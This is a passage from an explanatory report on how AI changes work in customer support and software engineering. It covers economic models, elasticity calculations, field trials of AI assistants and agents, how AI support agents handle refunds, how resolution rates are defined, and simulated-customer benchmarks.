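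Many support centres had already paid much of that cost when they set up their tiers, and the Pylon data does not suggest that hand-offs from AI are expensive. Both accounts could be right, because separation is cheap when a case looks difficult from the first message and expensive when the difficulty appears halfway through. Unpredictability alone does not protect a job. Receptionists cannot predict what visitors will want, but Coy reports Garicano's view that a kiosk may still replace them because few requests are hard to handle.

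Software engineering has more of the second trait. Developers learn how a program works by writing parts of it, and they use that knowledge to review colleagues' changes. If agents write most of the code, developers may find it harder to judge, and the price of AI doesn't reflect this drawback of splitting the job.

Even when a strong bundle protects the top job, the less expert role that used to do the automated task can disappear, according to the model in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026). A senior developer who used to give routine bug fixes to a junior colleague can give them to an agent instead, so the senior job stays whole but the employer does not hire the next junior. Gans also shows that AI can change which tasks make up a job without automating any of them, by reducing how much information people lose when work changes hands. For example, a good automatic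 summary of a support chat makes it easier to divide a case between two people.

The order of the steps also affects which ones AI takes over. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence in which AI can do several neighbouring steps in a row, a "chain", and a person checks only the last result. Suppose AI gets each step right 90 percent of the time, a check takes 10 minutes, and a wrong result means another attempt and another check. One AI step then takes about 11 minutes of a person's time on average. Suppose also that a developer can do the middle one of three steps by hand in 8 minutes. If the developer does that step and AI does the other two, the work takes about 30 minutes of the developer's time on average. If AI does all three and the developer checks once, it takes under 14. Giving AI the middle step therefore saves time,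 even though the developer is faster at that step alone.

This result assumes that checking the AI's work takes the same time whether it did one step or three. If checking all three takes more than 22 minutes, the chain no longer has an advantage. The longer reviews that Chen and Stratton found suggest that this limit applies in software.

Demirer and colleagues tested the model by combining lists of tasks with ratings of what AI can do and data on what people use Anthropic's models for. The steps AI carried out were consecutive far more often than would be expected by chance. Among similar steps, those next to steps done by AI were more likely to be done by AI too. AI did fewer of the steps suited to it when they were scattered through a process. A language model supplied the order of tasks for occupations, but the pattern also appeared in business processes that practitioners had put in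 order. These are correlations, and they could arise because neighbouring steps resemble each other in ways the ratings don't capture.

An earlier version by Demirer and colleagues compares preparing a lecture with tutoring. A lecturer can hand over research, slides and examples as one block and check the result. A tutor responds to the student every minute or so, which leaves no block to hand over. AI may therefore do little of a tutor's work until it can do the whole session. A support chat is much like tutoring, and a code change is much like preparing a lecture. In a chat, either a representative takes part in every exchange or AI runs the conversation alone. A developer can leave an agent to work for an hour and look at the result afterwards. This may be part of why support moved so directly from suggested replies to AI closing cases, while agents in software could take on longer and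 longer stretches of work and still leave the review to a person. (The model itself requires a human check at the end of every chain, so whether to drop that check is a separate question, which depends on the cost of errors.)

### Removing the easy tasks or the expert ones

Automation also changes who can do a job. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two occupations that computers transformed. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept those that required specialised knowledge and judgement. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking.

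| | 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Accounting clerks: average real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks: employment | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Inventory clerks: average real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 |

When a job loses its easy tasks, fewer people are qualified for what remains, so pay rises and employment falls. Losing expert tasks lowers pay and raises employment, because more people can do the job. Autor and Thompson found this pattern across 303 American occupations. They measured the expertise a task requires by the words in its description, counting a word as expert if it is rare and belongs to a recognisable field. Separately, employment tended to fall in occupations that lost tasks overall.

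The number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because each clerk got more done, so employers needed fewer of them, however many people were qualified. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that this explanation is plausible, but their model rules it out by assuming that the elasticity of demand is above one.

When AI closes the easy support cases, representatives are left with the harder ones, just as automation left accounting clerks with harder work. Economic theory predicts fewer representatives with higher pay as a result. But AI that suggests replies supplies some of the expertise, so less experienced people can do the job. If a centre uses both kinds of AI, the first raises its entry requirements while the second lowers them.

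For software, it is less clear which tasks require expertise. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) contrasts ride-hailing, where technology removed the need for expertise but people still drive, with accounting, where it removed the supporting tasks and left the expert ones. Developers will be like the accountants if writing code is a supporting task and the hard part is deciding what to build, but they could be more like taxi drivers if knowing how to code is what kept other people out of the job.

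There is some evidence that agents lower at least one barrier, the need to know a programming language before working in it. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 developers on GitHub. In the month when developers first used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Some may have started using the agent because they had just taken on a project in an unfamiliar language. All of them were also already programmers who could specify the work and check it, so we cannot tell from this result whether people who cannot program could do the same.

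### AI that works alone and AI that assists

Support tiers closely resemble a standard economic model of how companies organise knowledge, in which workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest to someone more knowledgeable. Suppose representatives solve 80 percent of their cases, and a specialist spends half as long on each escalated case as a representative spends on a case. In the time ten representatives take to handle one case each, they escalate two, which fills one specialist's time. If an AI assistant helps the representatives solve 90 percent, one specialist can support twenty of them.

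The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs put AI into this model. Their main prediction, as Quispe and Xu summarise it, is that autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable workers, while AI that can only assist benefits the least knowledgeable. In the example, autonomous AI that solves 80 percent of cases competes directly with the representatives. The specialist gains because the AI now supplies the difficult cases that make specialist knowledge valuable. An AI assistant instead helps representatives with problems they could not have solved alone, so they need the specialist less.

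Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, shows that the outcome also depends on whether there is more computing power than problems worth solving. If computing power is scarce, people keep their value because using them saves computing power. If it is abundant and AI is autonomous, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their work, and those who know more handle the exceptions. If it is abundant but every problem still needs a person somewhere, nobody is unemployed, and wages move closer together because deep knowledge adds less when everyone has a capable assistant.

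New problems can prevent the bad outcome, but somebody has to turn each vague need into a clear task that AI can attempt and a person can pay for. If doing so costs less than the solution is worth, companies will keep creating such tasks until computing power is scarce again. This seems much more likely in software than in support, because companies can always think of another program they would like but don't want more customer complaints.

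In these models, a worker who cannot solve a problem knows it and passes it on. Generative AI, however, often gives a wrong answer that looks right. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds such errors to the model, along with the time people spend finding and correcting them. When AI takes over junior workers' tasks, companies in the model hire fewer juniors and require them to know more, because they now have to check its output. When AI assists juniors, companies can require less knowledge of them. The same is true when AI takes over or speeds up experts' work, because help becomes easier to get. In each case, the number of workers per expert falls at first and rises only later, so demand for senior people can hold up for some time even if it eventually declines.

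The prediction about junior workers fits software, where developers check what agents produce, but it fits customer support less well because most AI answers reach customers without human review. Requirements for new support representatives are more likely to rise because the cases AI leaves to them are harder.

### How many jobs remain

None of these arguments gives a number of jobs. A simple formula can, if we are willing to assume a good deal:

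new employment = old employment × a^(1 − ε)

Here *a* is the labour needed per unit of output after automation, as a share of the labour needed before. The demand elasticity, *ε*, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If the price falls in proportion to the labour per unit, it drops to *a* times its old level and customers buy a^(−ε) times as much. Multiplying this quantity by the labour per unit gives total labour of a × a^(−ε), or a^(1 − ε), times its old level.

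Suppose AI closes 60 percent of a support centre's cases, and those cases used to take 40 percent of handling time. The remaining cases still need 60 percent of the original time, so a = 0.6. With an elasticity of 0.2, about 66 of every 100 jobs remain. In software, suppose coding takes 40 percent of developers' time and AI halves that. This saves 20 percent of their total time, so a = 0.8.

| Demand elasticity (ε) | Support jobs left of 100 (a = 0.6) | Software jobs left of 100 (a = 0.8) |
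|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 66 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 77 | 89 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 129 | 112 |

Employment stays at 100 when the elasticity of demand is exactly one. It falls if elasticity is lower, because customers buy too little extra to make up for the labour saved, and rises if elasticity is higher. Demand alone determines whether employment rises or falls, and AI's ability affects only the size of the change.

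There seem to be no good direct estimates of the elasticity for either occupation. Imas explains the rule but gives no figure for support or software. A low elasticity is reasonable for support because people contact a company when something has gone wrong, such as a missing parcel, and cheaper support does not make these problems more common. The elasticity is probably above zero, since a company can extend its hours and some customers who would have given up will ask for help. Fifty-five percent of service leaders told Gartner that they were handling more customers with stable staffing, but this does not establish a higher elasticity because those companies may have gained customers for reasons unrelated to cheaper support.

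For software, the range from 0.5 to 1.5 mostly reflects ignorance. Amazon's upgrade of 30,000 applications suggests that demand responds strongly to price, because Amazon probably would not have paid for the 4,500 years of developers' work needed to do it by hand. But in a calculation by the economists Jones and Tonetti, which Autor presents, infinitely productive AI in software raises GDP by only about 2 percent. The calculation assumes that the economy cannot easily substitute software for other things, which amounts to a demand elasticity of roughly 0.5. Autor and Thompson assume an elasticity above one for the occupations in their model. Economists' assumptions therefore fall on both sides of one, the elasticity above which employment grows and below which it shrinks.

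### Where the formula fails

The assumption about prices is the weakest part. If developers' pay makes up half the price of a program, saving 20 percent of their labour cuts the price by 10 percent at most. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls to 94 instead of rising to 112. The elasticity would have to be above 2.1 for jobs to grow. Most customers see no separate price for support. If the company keeps the savings as profit, demand does not change and 60 support jobs remain.

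The value of *a* is also hard to know. Halving the time spent on coding saves 20 percent of a developer's week only if everything else takes as long as before, but Chen and Stratton found that review took longer. If output rose by at most 12 percent with the same number of people, *a* was at least 0.89, not 0.8. Employment would then be between about 94 and 106 for elasticities from 0.5 to 1.5, a change that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary hiring and layoffs.

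The formula also treats all jobs in an occupation as the same and keeps the list of tasks fixed. If 100 jobs become 89, the remaining 89 may all be senior jobs, with no openings for beginners. New tasks could add positions that the formula does not count. Developers who use the time that automation saves to make a program better, as in the O-ring model, may attract more customers without any change in price.

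According to the formula, with an elasticity of 1.5 and only one percent of the original labour still needed, employment would be ten times as high as at the start. If AI took over that last one percent too, employment would fall to zero. No real market would grow enough for that tenfold rise, because customers eventually have all the software they want. But the O-ring model produces the same sudden drop, and a long rise in employment beforehand would not show that it was coming.

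## Experiments with AI assistants in both occupations

Researchers have measured how much labour AI saves in both occupations by giving a tool to some workers and not to others, then comparing how much they get done. Assistants usually raised output, often most for beginners, although experienced programmers in one careful trial worked more slowly with AI. The tools did not clearly help support representatives more than programmers, so their value as assistants does not explain why support centres were the first to let AI close cases.

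### Suggested replies in support

When the American business-software company introduced suggested replies in 2020, only two people were available to train its representatives. Each session took three hours, and managers sent members of the same team to different sessions to avoid disrupting the service. People with the same job in the same office therefore got the tool at different times, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure its effect. Using records of 3 million chats by 5,172 representatives, of whom 1,636 got the tool, they compared the change in each person's results after getting it with changes over the same months among people without it.

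Representatives resolved an average of 1.97 issues an hour before getting the tool and 0.30 more with it, a gain of 15 percent. Chats had averaged 43 minutes and became 3.7 minutes shorter, and representatives handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of chats resolved stayed about the same, so representatives do not seem to have gained speed by working carelessly.

Managers decided who got the tool first, and they may have favoured stronger staff, since the people who got it had already been resolving more issues than those who never did. It therefore matters that the study compares people with their own earlier results. Without adjusting for differences between people and in their experience, the estimated gain is 24 percent. The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 people, which pointed to a similar gain. But the researchers had no records of who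 was in its control group, so they used everyone without the tool as the comparison group.

Beginners and less skilled staff gained far more than the average. The least skilled fifth of representatives resolved 36 percent more issues an hour. The most skilled fifth resolved about as many as before, with a small drop in quality. New staff who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months.

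For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned its message-drafting tool to 2,895 of 5,940 representatives who had been in the job for less than a year. The tool suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the representative could send with one click, edit or ignore. Ni and colleagues found that representatives with access identified the problem 7.9 percent faster but finished the whole chat only 1.1 percent faster. Customers rated them 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale and were just as likely to return with the same issue within three days.

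These effects are so small partly because representatives used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that, among representatives who took up the tool, using it in every chat rather than never would shorten chats by about 4 percent. There was also less time to save, because a Taobao chat lasts under eight minutes, compared with around 40 at the business-software company. Representatives may also spend part of a Taobao chat waiting for a seller or for approval.

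The best fifth of Alibaba's representatives got lower ratings with the tool, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. These representatives were handling several chats at once. When they used the suggestions, they stayed away from each chat for longer and may have lost track of the conversation.

### How the tool spread good habits

The supplier trained the business-software company's tool on past chats labelled with their results, such as whether the representative resolved the issue and how long it took, giving more weight to chats by top performers. Good representatives do many things that nobody had written down, such as asking more questions before offering a solution so they don't spend time on the wrong problem. The model could learn such habits from examples and suggest them to a beginner during a chat.

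Two pieces of evidence suggest that this happened. First, weaker representatives began to write more like strong ones. The similarity between the two groups' writing rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means the same meaning, and the weaker group's writing changed more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this only suggestive, because customers may also have been asking about different things. Second, when the tool broke down, representatives who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Only those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start kept this gain. Breakdowns were rare, so the estimates are rough, but they suggest that representatives had learned something and were not just copying.

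In customer support, the AI assistant passed on some tacit knowledge, although generative AI is supposed to be best at codified knowledge. It could do this because support centres record their chats, which gave the supplier millions of examples of skilled people at work. Those recordings could also help train an AI that answers customers itself, so the best representatives may have supplied training material for a system that competes with them.

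Programmers may learn less from their assistants than customer support representatives do. In a randomised trial with 52 developers, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found that those with AI help scored lower on comprehension, except when they used it to get explanations instead of handing the work over. A representative has to read a suggested reply before sending it and then sees how the customer reacts, whereas a developer who delegates code can get a working result without understanding it.

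The tool also made support work more pleasant. Customers' messages became friendlier by about half a standard deviation, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6 percent of chats. Turnover among representatives with less than six months in the job fell by about 10 percentage points, from 25 percent. This last result is less certain, because the company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay. If it is right, assistance reduces the turnover that helped attract support managers to AI.

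### Copilot on a set task and at work

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng et al., 2023) reports the first well-known trial of Copilot. The researchers hired programmers on contract, randomly gave some of them Copilot, and asked everyone to write a simple web server, a program that sends out web pages on request, as quickly as possible. The Copilot group took 55.8 percent less time. According to the summary in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, participants underestimated how much Copilot had helped them.

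This is much larger than any average gain in the support studies, but the task suited the tool. The instructions listed what the server had to do, down to the error code for a missing file. The programmers did not have to find out what a customer wanted or make their code work with a large program that other people had written. Developers spend much of their week on these activities, so a real project is unlikely to take half as long.

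*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses experiments with developers doing their ordinary work. Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to a random group of developers before the rest. Across all 4,867 developers, those with Copilot completed 26 percent more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent, and results differed between the companies. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. It also reports that the companies designed and ran the experiments, while the researchers analysed the data.

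Two of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot. A larger concern is that a count of completed tasks does not measure their size or quality, whereas the support study counted issues that representatives had resolved. More activity does not necessarily produce more finished software, as Chen and Stratton later found when review became a bottleneck for coding agents.

### When experienced programmers were slower

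*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a METR study, tested newer tools on harder work. It followed 16 developers who regularly contributed to well-known open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The developers first listed 246 tasks they planned to do on those projects, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, though with so few developers the slowdown could have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent.

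The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Programmers in the Copilot trial had instead underestimated the time they saved. Programmers' impressions are therefore a poor guide to how much a tool helps, and even to whether it helps or hurts.

Unlike Peng's participants, these developers already knew their projects well, including many things that had never been written down for an AI to draw on. Their expertise probably left less for the tool to add, much as it did for the best support representatives. But the two software trials also used different tools and tasks, and 16 people are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

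METR started a second experiment in August 2025, by which time many developers were using coding agents. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less time, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. On their own, these figures would suggest a modest speedup or none.

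*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR does not trust the results of its experiment. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take the developer 20.

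Holding back a few tasks like that can hide almost all the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, while the other two take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, but if the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the study, the study will show no time saved. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not say how long the task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before.

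The same problem makes it hard to run trials that compare the latest coding agents with no AI. METR's newest trial, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The better model alone therefore made people 1.8 times faster, although this was a pilot with a single task. It remains unknown how much faster either group was than people without AI would have been.

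Agents do not help everywhere, however. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a few developers at a robotics company tried six tasks, some with a coding agent and some without. On the first day, the developers using the agent were no faster on any task. On one task, the developers without the agent finished in 38 and 42 minutes, while both developers with it failed to finish within the 60-minute limit. The trial is too small to show much about agents in general, but robotics code has to work with particular machines, and AI may lack the local knowledge this requires.

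### When AI answered the customers itself

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on an experiment Alibaba ran in August 2024, in which AI talked to customers directly. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 representatives to supervise an AI system for 17 days, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. The AI handled only standard problems, which made up 5.8 percent of the 680,676 chats in the study. Taobao assigned customers to representatives as before, so chance largely determined whether a customer with a standard problem got the AI.

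Supervisors could watch a chat and take it over, and a monitoring program alerted them when a chat seemed to be going wrong. But nobody had to approve the AI's messages before customers saw them. So if the AI finished a chat alone, it had handled the case end to end, even if a supervisor was watching.

For standard problems, chats in the group with AI were about 15 percent shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same issue within a week was 2.3 percentage points higher. That difference could be due to chance, but the true increase could also be about 5 points, so the data do not show that the AI solved problems as reliably as people did.

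Wang and colleagues then matched each chat the AI had started with a similar one handled entirely by a person. The table gives the differences, with the paper's logarithmic figures for duration converted to percentages.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Monitor found a problem beyond the AI | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
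| Monitor found a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor took over first | 12.3% | 10% longer | −3.2 points (uncertain) | −0.52 |

The AI finished just over a third of the chats it started. It only took standard problems, so the chats it finished made up about 2 percent of all chats. When it finished a chat without human help, it was fast and customers were no more likely to come back for more help, but they liked the service much less. Wang and colleagues think this was because of how the AI communicated.

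Passing a chat to a person worked well when the AI simply could not solve the problem, but badly once the customer was angry. By then the chat had usually gone on for some time, and the representatives who took over sent fewer messages and showed less initiative than in other escalated chats. The comparison probably makes the AI look worse than it was, because some of these customers would have been angry with a person too, and matching cannot fully adjust for that.

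Representatives who supervised AI did slightly better in the chats they handled themselves, where their ratings were 0.09 points higher and they switched away to other chats less often. Support cases therefore affect each other a little, because one representative handles about three at once and can give more attention to some when AI takes others. Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism works the same way, although the effect here is small.

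A sales experiment suggests that different workers benefit when AI handles part of a conversation instead of suggesting replies. In the experiment, described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), a chatbot dealt with customers first and filtered out those who were not interested. Skilled salespeople kept up their speed or improved, but less skilled ones became slower because the customers who reached them were harder to deal with. This fits Ide and Talamàs's prediction that AI working alone mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people.

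### Why a trial of an assistant cannot measure replacement

In a trial of an assistant, a person handles every case in both groups, so the result is the difference between a person with AI and a person without it. It does not measure how the AI would do alone. At the business-software company, representatives followed only 38 percent of the suggestions they received, and the tool usually made none in 30 to 40 percent of chats. The 15 percent gain includes the value of the representatives' judgement about which suggestions to ignore, and nobody knows what would have happened if customers had received every suggestion.

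A trial of an AI assistant may also not show how easily AI could replace people, because assistants help most on tasks that people do poorly. Even a new representative knows how to reset a password, so a suggested reply saves little time, but AI could probably reset the password without help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest time savings, about 14 percent, on moderately rare problems, compared with about 10 percent on the most common ones. Support centres later gave the common problems to AI. An employer who used the time savings in such a trial to choose which cases to automate could easily pick the wrong ones.

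Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could have handled the same number of issues with 12 percent fewer working hours. If customers received the saving as a lower price, and the elasticity of demand were 0.2, about 90 of every 100 jobs would remain. But they had no data on the company's overall demand for labour. The company could also have hired more beginners, because the tool made them productive quickly.

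A trial of replacement has to compare AI with the people it might replace. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) set up such a comparison in sales, on twenty websites with 59 human sales staff. Visitors got either an AI agent that identified itself as AI or a member of staff working a normal shift. The AI would count as good enough only if the data ruled out a shortfall in sales of more than 10 percent, a loss the researchers thought a company might accept because AI costs so much less. A similar trial in customer support could measure repeat contacts instead of sales. In software engineering, a company would have to release randomly chosen changes without review and count the faults that followed. Few companies would agree to do that with a program their customers depend on.

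Even a direct comparison between AI and people would measure only how well the work was done, and the employer would still have to decide how many people to keep. Changes in hiring take months to appear, but Alibaba's two experiments lasted four weeks and 17 days. The day after each experiment ended, the company gave the tool to all its representatives, which left no control group for measuring the effect on their jobs.

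## How AI support agents close cases, and how often

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's online chat that the kettle delivered yesterday is cracked and asks for a refund. In Alibaba's 2024 experiment, a supervisor could step into a chat like this at any moment. Many companies now leave the whole case to an AI support agent, a language model connected to the company's records and payment system.

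### One refund request, step by step

The agent first has to find out who is writing. In Salesforce's instructions for building a refund agent, the agent asks for an email address, fetches the customer's profile and either reports on an existing case or processes the refund. Anyone can type somebody else's email address, so a company may want stronger proof of identity before it pays. Intercom lets companies build a "Verify Identity" routine once and reuse it.

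Next, the agent searches the company's help pages and internal rules for passages about damaged goods. The model looks up the order by writing a request in a fixed format. The company's software runs the request and returns the order details: one kettle, $45, delivered yesterday, paid for by card. The model has no direct access to the database and can make only the kinds of request that the company allows.

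The agent must then check whether it may pay this refund, and a company doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement for that. In Fin, Intercom's AI agent, a company writes a procedure in plain language, as it would for a new employee. It adds fixed rules for steps such as date checks and spending limits, which Fin carries out exactly as written. The shop might allow refunds of up to $100 within 30 days of delivery. A persistent customer may be able to talk a language model into an exception, but arguing can't change the result when code checks a refund against the $100 limit. A person can decide on larger sums. DBOS, whose software lets programs resume after a crash, has a demonstration agent that emails an employee for approval when an order costs more than a set amount.

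The kettle is within the limits. The agent tells the customer that $45 will go back to their card, waits for them to agree, sends the refund request and confirms the refund once the payment system reports success. The agent should escalate the case to a representative, with its findings so far, if the order is too old, the payment fails or the customer asks for a person.

A menu-based chatbot offers buttons such as "Track my order" and "Returns", and someone has to write every path behind them in advance. According to Sacra's *Fin Turns Help Docs Into Agents*, Intercom's earlier bot could resolve about half of questions, but only after heavy set-up. A language model can interpret a complaint that nobody anticipated and choose the order of the steps to resolve it. But the newer agents still follow fixed rules, as the old bots did, for steps where a mistake would cost money.

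### What counts as a resolved case

Companies usually judge whether the AI solved the problem by what the customer does after its last answer. Fin counts a case as resolved if the customer either says that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* calls the first a confirmed resolution and the second an assumed one. If a customer is annoyed by the answer and closes the window, the case therefore counts as resolved, unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates the case first.

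Some of the detailed rules are stricter than this and some are looser. If Fin asks a question and the customer never replies, the case does not count. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even months later, Intercom takes the resolution off the bill. The rule mentions only the same conversation, so if the customer phones the next day instead, the case probably still counts as resolved. A company can also set Fin to collect information before it passes a customer to a person. If a customer asks for a person but gives up when Fin requests more details, the case counts as resolved.

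Older measures were even looser. Deflection, the usual measure for menu-based chatbots, counts anyone who opens a help page and does not then contact a person. Containment counts every conversation with an AI that ends without a handover to a person. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* argues that containment counts customers who gave up along with those who were satisfied. Assumed resolutions have the same problem to a lesser extent.

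To see how much the definition matters, suppose 1,000 customers contact a company and 800 of them reach its AI. Of those, 240 end up with a representative and 560 do not. Of the 560, 200 say that their problem is solved. The other 360 leave without a word, of whom 100 come back within three days by another route and 60 have given up. (These figures are illustrative.)

| What the company counts as resolved | Cases | Share of the AI's cases | Share of all cases |
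|---|---|---|---|
| Customer did not reach a person | 560 | 70% | 56% |
| Same, without those who came back | 460 | 58% | 46% |
| Same, without those who gave up | 400 | 50% | 40% |
| Customer said the problem was solved | 200 | 25% | 20% |

The company could truthfully advertise a rate of either 70 percent or 20 percent. Its AI solved 400 problems, but the company can't observe that number directly. It could find the 100 customers who came back by linking its chat, email and telephone records, as Alibaba did to look for repeat contacts, but it would have to ask customers to find the 60 who gave up.

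### The rates companies report

Almost all published resolution rates come from companies that sell the software. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) put Fin's average at 67 percent in March 2026, across more than 7,000 customers. Later that year, Fin's website reported 76 percent across more than 12,000 customers, with two million resolutions a week. Anthropic, whose model Fin used at the time, gave an average of 51 percent in an older, undated case study, *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates*. A rival, Fini, advertises roughly 80 percent. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* gives typical ranges of 40 to 60 percent for new users and 60 to 80 percent for established users in 2026.

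Fin has almost certainly improved, but better AI may not explain all of the rise from 51 to 76 percent. The average now covers thousands of companies that it did not in March, and the definition of a resolution changed recently, according to Fin's guide to its reports. The rate also counts only cases that Fin took part in. A separate measure, the automation rate, gives the share of all cases that Fin closes. It is the share Fin takes part in multiplied by the share of those it resolves. If Fin takes part in 60 percent of a company's cases and resolves 76 percent of them, it closes about 46 percent of all the company's cases.

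An early example from GitHub's own customer support shows that an AI assistant can resolve most of the cases it receives but help only a small share of customers. GitHub (2024) reported that the assistant in its support portal had resolved 60 percent of the cases presented to it since February of that year, or more than 20,000 customers' problems. But the assistant was optional, and 178,000 customers used the portal every month. That makes about 1.6 million visitors over nine months, counting people again in each month they returned, so the assistant solved a problem for little more than one in a hundred. Klarna and Salesforce have also published figures for their own support centres, mostly alongside statements about their staff.

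a16z has published much lower rates, using data from Pylon. AI closed about 35 percent of requests at companies that serve consumers and 15 percent at companies that serve other businesses. These seem to be shares of everything that came in, which would explain part of the difference from Fin's 76 percent. The rest may reflect different customers, different software or a different idea of what counts as closed.

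### Paying for each resolved case

Intercom charges 99 cents per resolution, so the definition of a resolution also affects how much buyers pay. In the example above, the company would pay $554.40 for 560 resolutions, but only 400 were real solutions, so each real solution would cost $1.39. That is still about a tenth of the median cost of a contact with a person, which may be why buyers accept a generous definition.

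A supplier that earns nothing when a customer asks for a person has a good reason to improve its AI, but an equally good reason to count doubtful cases as resolved or to make a person hard to reach. The buyer writes many of the escalation rules, so it can limit how hard it is to reach a person. Sher advises companies to have Fin hand over cases when it detects frustration.

In March 2026 Intercom began to charge for "outcomes", which include some cases that a person finishes. In a disputed card payment, for example, Intercom's AI agent, Fin, might collect the details and update the records, then pass the case to a representative because the business using Fin wants a person to confirm the decision. The business pays 99 cents if it set up that handover in advance, and nothing if the customer asked for a person or Fin could not answer. Intercom argues that full automation is not always appropriate,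 and that preparing a case for a representative is worth paying for. The number of cases a business pays for therefore no longer equals the number AI closed, although the published resolution rate still excludes planned handovers.

### Tests with simulated customers

Researchers can check whether a case was really solved by simulating the customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to play customers of a shop and an airline, each with a script that the AI being tested cannot see. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money. In the script, she is also in debt, sad and "very brief". The AI passes only if the shop's database ends up exactly as it should be and its replies include the facts the customer needed.

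OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, passed about 61 percent of the shop tasks and 35 percent of the airline tasks. The airline result was low partly because the test was flawed. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the airline test lists 24 of the 50 original tasks as having known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

Models now do far better on these tests. For *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated the tests into Japanese and repaired the faulty tasks they found. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 91 percent of the airline tasks, 85 percent of the shop tasks and 99 percent of a later set in which the AI has to guide customers through repairing faulty mobile phones. Yano and colleagues also found that the original scoring discarded attempts that repeatedly ended in an empty reply. One small model scored 93 percent on the airline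 tasks when those attempts were discarded and 29 percent when they were counted as failures.

The most demanding successor sets its tasks in a bank. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, gave the AI 698 documents to search, and an average task required information from about 19 of them. For example, a customer who has lost a wallet might ask to freeze a card when the bank's rules require the AI to cancel it. The best model passed 25.5 percent of tasks. Even when given the right documents, no model passed more than 40 percent, so applying the rules was difficult as well as finding them. Sierra, the company that developed the test, later reported in *τ-knowledge* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 37.4 percent. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max has since achieved the best score, 51.3 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

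The best AI can handle an ordinary shop's returns but still fails about half of these banking tasks. The test score doesn't predict a real bank's resolution rate, because the researchers chose difficult cases and most real customers ask easier questions. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also calls simulated customers unreliable stand-ins for human users, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that they behaved differently from real people playing the same part.

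### One success and twenty

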